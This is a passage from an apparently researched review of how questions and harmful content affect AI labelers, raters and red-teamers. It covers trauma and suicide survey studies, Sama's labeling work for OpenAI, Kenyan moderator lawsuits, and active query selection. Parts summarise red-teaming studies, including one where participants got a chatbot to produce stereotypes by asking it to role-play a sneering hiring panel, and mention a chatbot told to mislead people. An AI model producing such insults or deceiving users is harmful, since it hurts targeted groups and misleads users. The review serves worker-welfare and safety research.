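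Feedback probably makes a false premise more harmful, but the evidence comes mainly from one chatbot that its designers had told to mislead people, and after a week its effect was no longer significantly larger than the survey's. Feedback can also introduce arguments the person has never heard. Li and colleagues saw no shift in preferences when their model asked questions and did not respond to follow-ups, whereas opinions did shift when the voice model replied with its own evidence. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the replies caused the shift, but that explanation fits the results better than the idea that any question about a preference changes it.

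Repetition is the least tested of the suspected causes. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that repeated suggestions increase false memories, but they, Li and colleagues, and Frantzi and colleagues each questioned people in a single session. Wood and colleagues examined whether asking more questions has a larger effect on behavior, but the number of questions did not stand out as a factor in their combined analysis. None of these studies followed people through weeks of questions from the same assistant, so they can't show whether an app that asks about someone's body every evening would gradually change what that person cares about.

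A question's effect depends partly on its subject, because people can check the question against what they already know or believe. Someone with a vivid memory of an event, or a firm view about it, can do this more easily than someone who glimpsed a robbery on a silent video or who has never thought about which characters belong in an email address. "Which time zone should the report use?" carries little risk for a user who knows the answer. "Why did you decide against the cheaper supplier?" is riskier if the user barely remembers the meeting and the assistant has only guessed that they made such a decision.

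## Measurements of distress from sensitive questions and harmful content

A question can hurt someone without changing what they remember or want. Ethics committees, which review studies on people in advance, have long worried about this because psychologists often need to ask about violence, abuse and suicide. As a result, psychologists have measured how upsetting such questions are far more carefully than AI developers have measured labelers' distress.

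### A single painful question

Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues (2015), in *Does it hurt to ask?*, combined the reactions of 73,959 adults, in 70 samples, to taking part in trauma research. Taking part caused some immediate distress, but it wasn't extreme. People with a history of trauma or with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) felt more of it, especially in interviews, but they too generally found the experience positive and didn't regret it. DiLillo pointed out in *Study* (2015), a University of Nebraska-Lincoln news report on the analysis, that participants in well-run research are in a safe place and can leave whenever they like.

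Rates of distress vary widely around the average. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites another meta-analysis, in which about 25% of adults reported distressing effects from trauma research, but the middle half of the figures ranged from 4.3% to 50%. Some of this variation may come from how researchers ask. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* describes a study by Resick and colleagues of 100 women with PTSD, who had three days of assessment before therapy. The questionnaires distressed 8% of them, the clinical interview 19%, and talking about the trauma itself 53%.

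Even so, 95% of these women were willing to go through similar assessments again. They were seeking treatment, and the assessment was a step toward it. A labeler who reads about abuse for an AI company is paid but has no similar personal reason to find the distress worthwhile.

*Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005) tested the common fear that asking about suicide could plant the idea ("iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by a test or treatment). Gould and colleagues studied 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. They randomly assigned classes to a survey with or without questions about suicide, then surveyed everyone again two days later. In the second survey, 4.7% of the students who had seen the suicide questions reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others. Chance could easily produce that gap (p = 0.49), although a trial of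 this size can't rule out a real increase of about two percentage points. The two groups also had similar distress scores immediately after the first survey (5.5 and 5.1) and two days later (4.3 and 3.9).

High-risk students did no worse. Depressed students who had seen the questions were less distressed than those who hadn't, and PsychiatryOnline reports that fewer of them had suicidal thoughts (18.9% versus 23.8%). Gould suggested that the questions may have been a relief, because students are often afraid to raise the subject themselves.

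Later reviews found similar results. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled the results of 13 articles and found no significant harm. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 18 studies and found a small drop in suicidal thoughts, of 0.13 standard deviations, and about 29% lower odds of suicidal behavior. The drop is weak evidence of a benefit, because the review measured at least some of it by comparing the same people before and after the questions, and people who join a study at a bad time often improve anyway. But a drop would be unlikely if the questions did serious harm. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, a randomized trial among primary-care patients with signs of depression, also found no sign that screening made people feel that life was not worth living.

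A health assistant therefore has little reason to avoid asking a user directly about suicidal thoughts, and good reason to ask if the user seems to be in danger. But researchers normally plan what to do when someone answers yes, and a developer would need a plan too.

### Unwelcome thoughts

Most of these studies looked for harm and didn't find it, which is weaker than showing that any harm is negligible. Paing, O'Keefe and colleagues tried to show the stronger claim in *Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?*. They decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.2 standard deviations would be too small to matter, then tested whether the true effect was likely to be that small.

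In their first experiment, 337 people answered 37 items about depression and anxiety and 37 neutral items about personality, in random order. They rated their distress at 2.16 out of 10 after the mental-health items and 2.02 after the neutral ones, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations that fell within the limit. The difference in tiredness was slightly larger (4.56 against 4.40), and the researchers could not dismiss it as negligible. The two sets were the same length, so it seems that sensitive questions can be a little more tiring to answer than neutral ones.

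In the second experiment, 871 people answered either 40 questions about symptoms of trauma, such as flashbacks, or 40 about personality. Distress was almost identical in the two groups (38.1 and 37.3 out of 100). But those who answered the trauma questions agreed more that the research made them think about things they didn't want to think about (an average of 2.75 against 1.94 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations).

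So a question can be clearly unwelcome and still have no measurable effect on distress. A developer who asks labelers only how upset they feel would miss that a question was unwelcome. The trauma questionnaire was also fairly mild. It asked about symptoms but not the events behind them, and most people finished the whole study in a few minutes.

### Asking every day

In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) surveyed 82 people with current suicidal thoughts four times a day for 21 days. On average, participants completed 78% of the surveys. The mood ratings they gave in the surveys neither improved nor worsened over the three weeks. Afterwards, 69% called the experience positive, but 22% said it had worsened their mood, and 18% said it had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with PTSD or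 more severe symptoms were more likely to report these harms.

Both measures can be right, because an average can stay the same when some people get worse and others improve. Interviews in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* suggest that this happens. Some participants said frequent surveys only reminded them of suicidal thoughts they already had, and some found the surveys helped them put those thoughts in perspective. Others said the thoughts became more frequent or more intense.

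An app that asks about a user's body or mood every evening is more like these studies than like a single questionnaire. Most of its users would be in much less danger than Kivelä's participants, so the figure of about one in five probably doesn't apply to them. It does show that a developer should look for the minority who react badly, since they may not show up in the average.

### Putting a price on a life

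Some questions offend people because of the comparison they require. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied "taboo trade-offs", in which someone weighs a sacred value, such as a child's life, against money. In one experiment, people were outraged just by considering whether to allow markets in things like human organs and the right to adopt orphans.

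In another experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a transplant to save a young boy or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned an administrator who spent the money on other needs. They also thought less of one who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who did so at once. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, which the researchers call a tragic trade-off, long deliberation made the administrator look better. People seem to regard even thinking about the price of a life as a moral failing, and answering a question about that price requires them to think about it.

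An AI system that learns values from pairwise comparisons could easily generate such questions. Suppose a system that helps a hospital plan its budget asks a nurse, "Which is worse, one additional death or five million dollars in extra costs?" The question may anger the nurse, who may protest by answering that the death is worse, whatever the amount. The system could then wrongly conclude that the nurse would spend any sum to prevent one death.

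If the money would otherwise pay for other patients' treatment, the system could ask about those patients instead. The experiments suggest that people will find this question painful but legitimate. The question would be misleading if the money would otherwise go to shareholders.

The experiments measured people's immediate reactions to a fictional case, so they don't show whether forced comparisons between lives and money cause lasting distress, or how answering hundreds of these questions affects a labeler. They support avoiding such questions mainly because the answers may be poor evidence and people may find the questions insulting.

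### People who see harmful material at work

Content moderators decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules. Their work resembles that of labelers who classify harmful text, and researchers have studied them with validated questionnaires. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025) surveyed moderators at one company, 80% of whom responded. It used the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of psychological distress, and compared the results with those of an earlier study of moderators.

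Across the two studies, 25% to 33% of moderators scored in the moderate-to-severe range, 33% to 50% had scores that suggested clinical depression, and more than a quarter had low wellbeing. For comparison, the paper cites a study in which 17.2% of students scored in the moderate-to-severe range, so the rate among moderators was about 1.5 to 2 times as high.

Students are a convenient comparison group, but they differ from moderators in age, income and working conditions. Call center workers with similar pay and shifts would be better. Without such a group, the survey can't show how much of the distress comes from the content and how much from the job or from problems that people had before they were hired.

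Comparing moderators with one another avoids part of this problem. Those who saw distressing content every day reported more psychological distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, than those who saw it less often. The earlier study found the same. In both studies, though, frequency of exposure had no significant link with wellbeing. These results are consistent with the content causing harm, but the researchers did not assign people to different amounts of exposure, and a distressed person might also remember seeing more of it.

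Surveys like this reach only current moderators. They miss anyone who left because the work made them ill, so the true rate of harm could be higher. Workers' testimony and lawsuits cover some of those people but aren't enough to estimate a rate.

### What AI developers measured in 2022

Two AI developers published wellbeing surveys of their own workers in 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers for red-teaming, which means deliberately provoking a model into harmful output. These workers wrote 38,961 attacks. In a separate task, other workers read 1,000 of the resulting conversations, rated how successful each attack was and labeled its subject.

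The researchers first interviewed professionals who had dealt with the safety of workers exposed to harmful content, and then adopted several safeguards:

- The instructions described the kind of material people might see and explained why Anthropic was collecting it.
- Red-teamers chose their own topics, and the instructions urged them to stay within what they could tolerate.
- Reviewers saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it.
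- Reviewers earned at least 20 dollars an hour, so they had no quota to meet.
- Reviewers shared a chat channel with one another and with the research staff.
- The researchers encouraged people to take breaks, go for a walk and alternate with less harmful tasks.

Most of the red-teamers were paid $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations rather than by the hour. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of pay rewards speed, and some workers reused one template to produce many similar attacks.

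The published wellbeing scores come from the reviewers. The researchers sent them an optional survey, at first after every ten tasks (100 conversations), asking how much the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Because staff sent the survey by hand through the chat channel, responses were sporadic, and they received only 49 from a pool of 15 people. Average scores for negative emotions were low: 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 each for "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid", and 0.16 for "hostile". "Attentive" scored highest at 1.73, while "inspired" averaged only 0.92.

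These figures suggest that the typical reviewer was not very upset, but a few may have been. An average of 0.31 over 49 responses comes to about 15 points in total, which could come from fifteen responses of "slightly upset" or four near the top of the scale. Positive feelings were also fairly weak, so the claim that reviewers enjoyed the work depends mostly on their comments. One wrote, "Happy to do more of these," which may have expressed enjoyment, a wish for more paid work, or both.

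The other survey comes from *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The researchers trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats. Some raters tried to make it break a given rule, and others read finished conversations and judged whether it had. The researchers limited how many examples of each harm they collected and how often one rater could see certain kinds. They raised the limits only if raters did not report harm, and raters could skip any task or rule without losing pay.

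After each task involving a harmful topic, raters answered a survey about how much the language had affected their wellbeing compared with similar tasks without such language. In two pilots, with 20 and 100 raters, 7 people reported less impact than from similar tasks, 7 reported about the same, and the other 106 said they had seen no harmful language. The pilots are therefore evidence that Sparrow rarely produced harmful language, but they provide very little evidence about how people cope when it does.

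In the main study, raters reported a worse impact in 12 of 533 surveys on provoking the chatbot (2.3%), as did 13 of the 209 people who judged finished conversations (6.2%). The first figure is hard to interpret if most of those surveys, as in the pilots, came from people who saw nothing harmful. If the share who saw something harmful was the same as in the pilots, only about 62 of the 533 surveys would count, and the rate would be 19% (12 of 62). The real share is unknown.

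Raters' comments described problems that the percentages don't measure. One said that just being asked to consider a topic could be upsetting, even with the option to skip it. Two said they had skipped a conversation about sex because it made them uncomfortable, but people who judged conversations had to read them before deciding whether to skip, so they had already seen the content. Others felt bad about what they had typed to provoke the chatbot. In response, Glaese and colleagues added a statement acknowledging that raters might not believe what they wrote.

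### Attacking a stereotype about oneself

Developers sometimes want red-teamers from the group a model might insult, because members of that group notice subtle slights that others miss. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured how this work affects them. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to people from prestigious universities in the capital. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot produce insults and stereotypes about people like them. Participants succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, for example by asking the chatbot to play a sneering member of a hiring panel.

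Participants filled in psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the task.

| Measure | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Increased | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Increased | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Increased | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Regard for their own group | Decreased | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | Not significant | – | 0.241 |
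| Positive emotions | Not significant | – | 0.708 |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, a value of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of people were more distressed after the task than before it. Paing and colleagues got 0.10 from a similar calculation for their first experiment, but they compared two questionnaires instead of measuring people before and after.

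Five of the 20 participants reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. One participant said that when the chatbot spoke, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me," because its training data came from society at large. Some people found it comforting when the chatbot refused to insult them, but writing the prompts could still be upsetting. One participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the chatbot call them inferior.

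Participants also reported benefits. They felt proud of successful attacks, became more critical of AI output, and believed they were helping to protect others like them. They described these benefits in interviews with the researchers who had designed the project and had told them at the start how red-teaming makes AI safer, so some may have been repeating that message. Fourteen of the 20 thought 45 minutes was too short, but people can want to continue even when they are highly distressed, as the women with PTSD also showed.

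The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the insults from that of a demanding task performed under observation. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating also had larger increases in negative emotions. Participants completed the second questionnaire before a guided meditation and a debriefing, so it probably recorded distress near its peak. Nobody followed up with them later. With only 20 people, the study could also have missed a modest fall in personal self-esteem.

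On the other hand, the increase occurred even though Kim and colleagues had taken more precautions than most labeling projects are likely to. They excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, paid people in full if they stopped early, and had researchers trained in counseling psychology watch for distress.

### Why the results differ

Glaese et al. were surprised that so few of their raters reported harm, because 62.3% of raters in an earlier study by Welbl et al. said that labeling toxic text was worse for their wellbeing than labeling other text. Glaese et al. suggest that mixing harmful and harmless rules, and letting people skip tasks, may have protected their raters, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that Welbl's raters were judging toxicity, while most people in Sparrow's pilots never saw toxic text.

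The amount of exposure probably explains much of the gap in distress between trauma surveys and content moderation. Someone answering 40 questions about flashbacks finishes in minutes, whereas a moderator may face distressing posts every day for years. But brief exposure can still hurt if the material is personal enough, as in the 45-minute red-teaming sessions in South Korea.

Anthropic's red-teamers also had more control over the material, since they chose their subjects, while moderators generally have to deal with whatever users have posted. *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents* describes a study in which Chu and colleagues made sure participants knew they could pass on a question, take a break or stop without a good reason. Only 3 of 186 judged taking part negatively. The study had no comparison group without these assurances, so it can't show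 that they caused the good result, but they take almost no effort to provide.

Advance warnings can also make questions look safer than they are. In *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research*, students in Northern Ireland answered explicit questions about sexual trauma, and those who had experienced it reported no more drawbacks than those who hadn't. The researchers think that clear warnings in their advertisements may have reduced distress. The warnings may also have kept away the people who would have found the questions hardest, which is good for those people but leaves their reactions out of the results.

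Selection of this kind affects nearly all of these studies. Kim and colleagues screened out vulnerable applicants. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 red-teamers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, presumably because people who disliked the task soon stopped. A developer who surveys only the people still working on a project will therefore tend to underestimate the distress it causes. Counting the people who left and asking them why would help correct this.

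The wording of a survey also affects what it measures. DeepMind asked raters to compare the impact of one task with that of another, which requires them to notice an effect and identify its cause. Workers who fill out the CORE-10 report their recent state without explaining it. The CORE-10 can therefore detect distress that workers don't blame on their job, but it also counts distress unrelated to it.

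Both AI developers also paid the people they surveyed. Anthropic removed identifying details from its survey responses, but a worker who hopes for more tasks may still hesitate to complain in a survey run by the client. An independent researcher with access to former workers would get more credible answers.

### Which material is worse

A history of trauma is the best-supported risk factor for distress. Jaffe and colleagues found more distress among people with such a history, and *Talking about trauma*, a review of 17 studies with 40,660 young people, found that those with trauma or its symptoms were more vulnerable. A labeler with this history can therefore find a question about an assault very painful even when other labelers find it routine.

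Kim and colleagues provide direct evidence that material aimed at the labeler's own group causes short-term harm. They don't show that such material is worse than other harmful material, because nobody in their study attacked a stereotype about a different group. They suggest that the same output might have felt more distant if aimed at another group, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

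The evidence on sexual material is mixed. Paing and colleagues describe an experiment by Cook and others that compared several kinds of sensitive survey with a control. The experiment found few effects, apart from a small and temporary drop in positive feelings among people who answered questions about sexual violation. This weakly suggests that such questions are worse than others. The two Sparrow raters who skipped a sexual conversation show that some people object to such material, but not how common this is.

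Material involving the abuse of children is widely presumed to be the most distressing to review. Kim and colleagues cite research in which moderators who reviewed it had intrusive thoughts, emotional numbness, and symptoms resembling PTSD at levels comparable to those of emergency responders. This is strong evidence that the work can be dangerous. It doesn't establish that the material is worse than videos of torture, for example, because it compares moderators with people in a different occupation. An experiment to find out would be hard to justify, and a developer doesn't need one to keep such material away from labelers whenever possible.

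The idea that graphic detail makes things worse is also mostly an assumption. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* found no medium or large lasting harm from immersive suicide scenarios in virtual reality, among either healthy or at-risk participants. This finding makes it less likely that a single graphic scene, shown with consent in a careful study, does serious lasting damage to most people. It is not evidence of safety for a labeler who has to compare two graphic descriptions several hundred times a week.

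Because distress depends so much on personal history, a developer can't make a labeling task safe just by banning a list of topics. Asking labelers about their past would identify some of those at risk, but it would also make them disclose private matters to a company that decides whether they get work. Letting each labeler rule out topics beforehand, without giving a reason, avoids that problem, provided that they lose no pay and that the topic descriptions aren't upsetting to read.

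## Workers' accounts, investigations and court cases

Between November 2021 and March 2022, about three dozen people in Nairobi read and labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation of the project, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. The project is the best-documented case of harm from labeling text for an AI company.

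### Labeling text for OpenAI

OpenAI wanted the labels to train a detector for toxic text, which it later built into ChatGPT. It sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, some describing child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail. Sama split the workers into three teams, each assigned one subject, so a worker would have faced the same kind of material shift after shift.

The workers and the companies gave Perrigo different accounts of the conditions.

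| | Workers and documents | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70, according to Sama |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time, according to Sama |
| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74, according to Sama |
| Limits on exposure | All four workers described lasting mental harm | OpenAI understood that Sama limited exposure and let workers opt out without penalty |

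The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 per shift, a worker has about two minutes for each, too short for most people to read 1,000 words. At 70 per shift, a worker has almost eight minutes for each, which is more reasonable, but still has to read dozens of these passages a day.

Some passages were also hard to classify. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether an explicit story counted as sexual violence if the victim's consent became ambiguous partway through. The document recording the question contains no reply. Active query selection would tend to select borderline cases like this one, which labelers have to read closely.

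One man had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage about bestiality, which he called "torture". He said he read several such passages a week and by Friday was disturbed. All four workers said pressure to be productive made counseling sessions rare, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions.

OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. But Sama paid commissions for speed and accuracy, so workers could be under pressure to hurry even if OpenAI never asked them to. OpenAI chose the text but left Sama to control how much of it each worker read.

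Workers who used their right to opt out of explicit material would presumably also have lost pay. The most junior labelers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. When the project ended, most of the workers moved to other work without the bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the labeling had been "a way to provide for our families".

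Sama ended the project eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories during a separate pilot. A billing document shows that Sama delivered 1,400 images and classed some as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication, and said it had not opened them. Four Sama employees said they were told the real reason was a TIME article about the company's work for Facebook. Managers also told workers they didn't want to expose them to such content again. Neither Sama nor OpenAI described any monitoring that showed how the text labelers were coping.

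Four people are a small sample, and those most affected may have been the most willing to talk to a reporter. But they made up about one in nine of the team, so if their accounts are accurate, lasting harm was fairly common on this project even if every other worker was fine.

### Newer accounts of pace and support

Labelers have continued to describe similar problems. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the news agency AFP about labeling photographs of crime scenes (*Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, Dawn, 2025). Labelers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds and trace their outlines, and Kanyugi said that they received no mental health support. Tracing a wound requires looking at it for longer than the second or two needed to decide whether a photograph is violent, so the form of a question can increase exposure even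 when the material stays the same.

Michael Geoffrey Asia, the association's secretary general, had a similar job annotating every frame of pornographic videos for eight hours at a stretch. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Asia developed insomnia, PTSD and sexual problems after months of this work. But Asia also had a second job exchanging sexual messages with strangers while posing as different characters, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the labeling. The association is campaigning for better mental health services and an end to strict confidentiality agreements, which may discourage other workers from describing what they see.

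In the United States, the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 data workers with 15 interviews. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey also found that 87% regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

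These figures cover data work in general, so they are better evidence of rushed work and poor training than of distress. Health insurance is only a rough guide to whether a worker can see a therapist. The report comes from a union that campaigns on these issues and may hear more often from dissatisfied workers. Still, a labeler without enough time or training is likely to give worse answers, which should concern a developer even if nobody is upset.

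### Cases in American and Kenyan courts

Workers in the United States have filed several lawsuits against Scale AI, a large data-labeling company. According to Dawn, they accuse it of withholding pay, misclassifying employees as contractors, and exposing people to traumatizing content without adequate safeguards. Some said they had to discuss topics such as "How to poison a person?" with a chatbot. The cases were still in progress in October 2025. Scale AI declined to comment on them, but said it always warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop at any time, and offers an anonymous support hotline. The option to stop protects workers less if they lose pay by using it.

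The Kenyan cases concern Facebook's content moderators rather than AI labelers, but many of the moderators also worked for Sama. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, former moderator Daniel Motaung sued in May 2022, seeking compensation, an independent audit of Sama's office, and the same health care for outsourced moderators as for employees of Meta, Facebook's owner. He alleges that the work damaged his and his colleagues' mental health.

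About 185 other moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* reports that they want compensation for low pay and damage to their mental health. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that they are asking for $1.6 billion and that Facebook and Sama have defended their employment practices.

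In June 2023, a judge in the second case ordered Meta and Sama to provide "proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care" until the court had decided the moderators' petition (Mc Laughlin, 2023, *Kenyan Employment Court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*). The order was temporary, so it wasn't a finding that the work had made anyone ill. The German broadcaster DW reports that the court also regarded Meta as the moderators' "principal" employer. If other courts took the same view of AI developers, the developers would find it harder to leave labelers' mental health entirely to a contractor.

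Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023. Meta argued that it had no operations in Kenya and did not employ the moderators directly, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed. In February 2026, the labor court postponed its rulings in both cases, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In April, it ruled for 187 former moderators in a case over alleged labor rights violations, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). Such violations can include unfair dismissal, so the ruling is not in itself evidence that the content caused psychological injuries.

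The dispute was still going on in November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a renewed call by the Oversight Lab, a human rights organization, for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. In another lawsuit, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings from Meta and Sama (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

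So far, the reported Kenyan rulings mainly concern whom the moderators can sue and what protection they should have in the meantime. They provide little evidence about how often the work causes illness or which material is most harmful.

### Why upsetting tasks arrive without warning

Many labelers find short jobs on crowdsourcing platforms, where each task's designer decides how to describe it. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 designers of tasks with sensitive content, 16 from industry and 7 from universities. The paper opens with a scenario assembled from real reports, in which a worker accepts a job called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages to a suicide crisis line. The title is accurate but doesn't mention that the messages involve suicide, which the worker most needed to know.

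Designers often guessed how much workers could tolerate. One assumed that most workers had already seen so much harmful material online that more of it would not affect them. Another considered whether the share of negative content was high enough to justify a warning, which is a poor test if a single passage can give someone recurring visions.

Others worried that a warning would influence people's answers. One designer described telling workers that a task collected opinions about "a computer system" without mentioning the sensitive topic. Another didn't use a platform's filter for people who had agreed to see sensitive material, because the study needed people who would react to it. That may produce more natural reactions, but it also sends the material to people who never agreed to see it.

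A warning such as "Some of these messages describe self-harm" lets workers know what to expect without suggesting which emotion to label. Designers may reasonably worry that a warning will influence answers. If they suspect that even this one does, they could test different warnings on people who have already agreed to read such messages.

Warnings and screening can also slow a project down. Two designers feared that these steps would leave them with too few workers, and one suspected that a platform might rank an unpopular task lower. Designers faced little pressure to warn or screen workers. One designer's company had a policy on informing workers but imposed "no consequences" for ignoring it. Ethics boards had exempted all the university designers' projects from their stricter rules on human research.

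A worker who can leave a task at any time may still lose money by leaving. One designer told workers that quitting partway through wouldn't affect them negatively, although they would lose their pay for the task. If the warning was vague, a worker may discover the problem only after doing much of the work, when quitting would leave the most work unpaid.

Designers may not find out when this happens. On one platform, the feedback form appeared only at the end of a task, so people who left early because they were upset never saw it. One designer stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints. Another, who did read the comments, was surprised to learn that one worker blamed a task for PTSD.

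Warnings might even improve the data. One designer noticed that workers who hadn't been properly warned gave more short, vague answers, perhaps because they were trying not to think about the material. Qian and colleagues didn't test this, and the interviews can't show how common these practices are. But designers who volunteer to discuss risks to workers are probably more careful than most, so the problems they describe may be worse elsewhere.

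### What content workers say they need

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who did content moderation, data labeling or red-teaming, and interviewed 22. In workshops, 14 workers then commented on the researchers' recommendations.

Many participants wanted clearer warnings before they took the job. One said their own team was advertising a job with an "absurdly vague" description. Another suggested asking new workers which material they were comfortable with and offering alternatives. Workers could then avoid certain topics without having to refuse a task a manager had already assigned.

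The workers disagreed about what kind of support works. Group therapy reassured one person that colleagues were having similar experiences. Another considered the sessions at work a waste because participants couldn't discuss problems from outside the job. A third said the wellbeing sessions weren't open to people employed by outside vendors. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend flexible support, as well as tools that let people adjust their exposure.

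Workers also objected to targets based only on hours or the number of items reviewed, and wanted employers to consider the severity of the material. One said they would be less likely to attend even a useful career event if it took time from their assigned production hours. The workers at Sama described the same problem with counseling. When an employer offers support but still expects the usual output, workers have to choose between the two.

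Doing their job better could also make red-teamers feel worse about themselves. One found it reassuring to use prompts from a prepared list because they hadn't thought of the harmful requests themselves.

The survey's average results were much milder than the accounts from Kenya, although 61% of participants worked with content for 30 to 40 hours a week. They rated their sleep between "fair" and "good", and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale. But 78% were full-time employees, and all of them had access to professional support. Technology companies and their contractors also helped distribute the survey, so it probably missed some of the worst workplaces.

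Among these workers, longer exposure was associated with worse sleep. The correlation was 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for consecutive hours spent on content each day. This suggests that breaks may matter as well as total hours, though people with more demanding jobs may sleep badly for other reasons.

### Separating the material from the job

Some symptoms are easier than others to trace to the material. Recurring visions of something described in a passage are hard to attribute to low pay. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a Facebook moderator at Sama who began seeing friends' faces in the shadows after just a few weeks. Insomnia and depression are harder to trace because they have many possible causes. Kanyugi, for example, blamed labelers' anxiety and depression on working up to 20 hours a day.

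Working conditions may explain much of why Sama's labelers fared worse than the reviewers who reported little distress in Anthropic's 2022 survey. Those reviewers also read harmful text, but they earned at least $20 an hour, had no quota, and could skip any conversation after seeing a preview. Even by Sama's figures, its labelers earned less than a fifth of that. The labelers may also have read worse text, since OpenAI sent Sama graphic descriptions of abuse, while Anthropic's reviewers read attempts to provoke a chatbot, many of which failed.

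Comparing the two projects therefore can't show whether better conditions would have protected the workers at Sama. Developers could find out more without exposing anyone to worse material. They could randomly vary the number of passages per shift or the length of breaks among labelers who already do this work and agree to take part, while guaranteeing everyone full pay for skipped items and keeping in touch with those who leave.

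## Tests of methods for asking fewer, easier and less harmful questions

Active query selection aims to reduce the number of comparisons that labelers have to read. An algorithm picks the next question, with the goal of getting more information from each answer so that fewer are needed. A well-known problem is that an algorithm that simply picks the question whose answer it is least able to predict tends to choose questions that people can't answer.

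*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its user wants it to move. At first, the robot considers every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second equally likely. A question that splits this range in half seems to rule out the most possibilities, so the robot asks whether the user would rather it reached for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. The user can't see the difference and has to guess.

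### What an answer is worth

A better rule subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew what the person wanted:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | preference)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a question with two possible answers, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term of the rule is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's uncertainty when choosing, averaged over the preferences they might have.

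Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer speed or caution, and the robot can ask one of three questions.

| The two options | Chance that a user who prefers speed picks the first | Chance that a user who prefers caution picks the first | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the preference were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | 95% | 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
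| Nearly alike | 55% | 45% | 1 bit | 0.99 bits | 0.007 bits |
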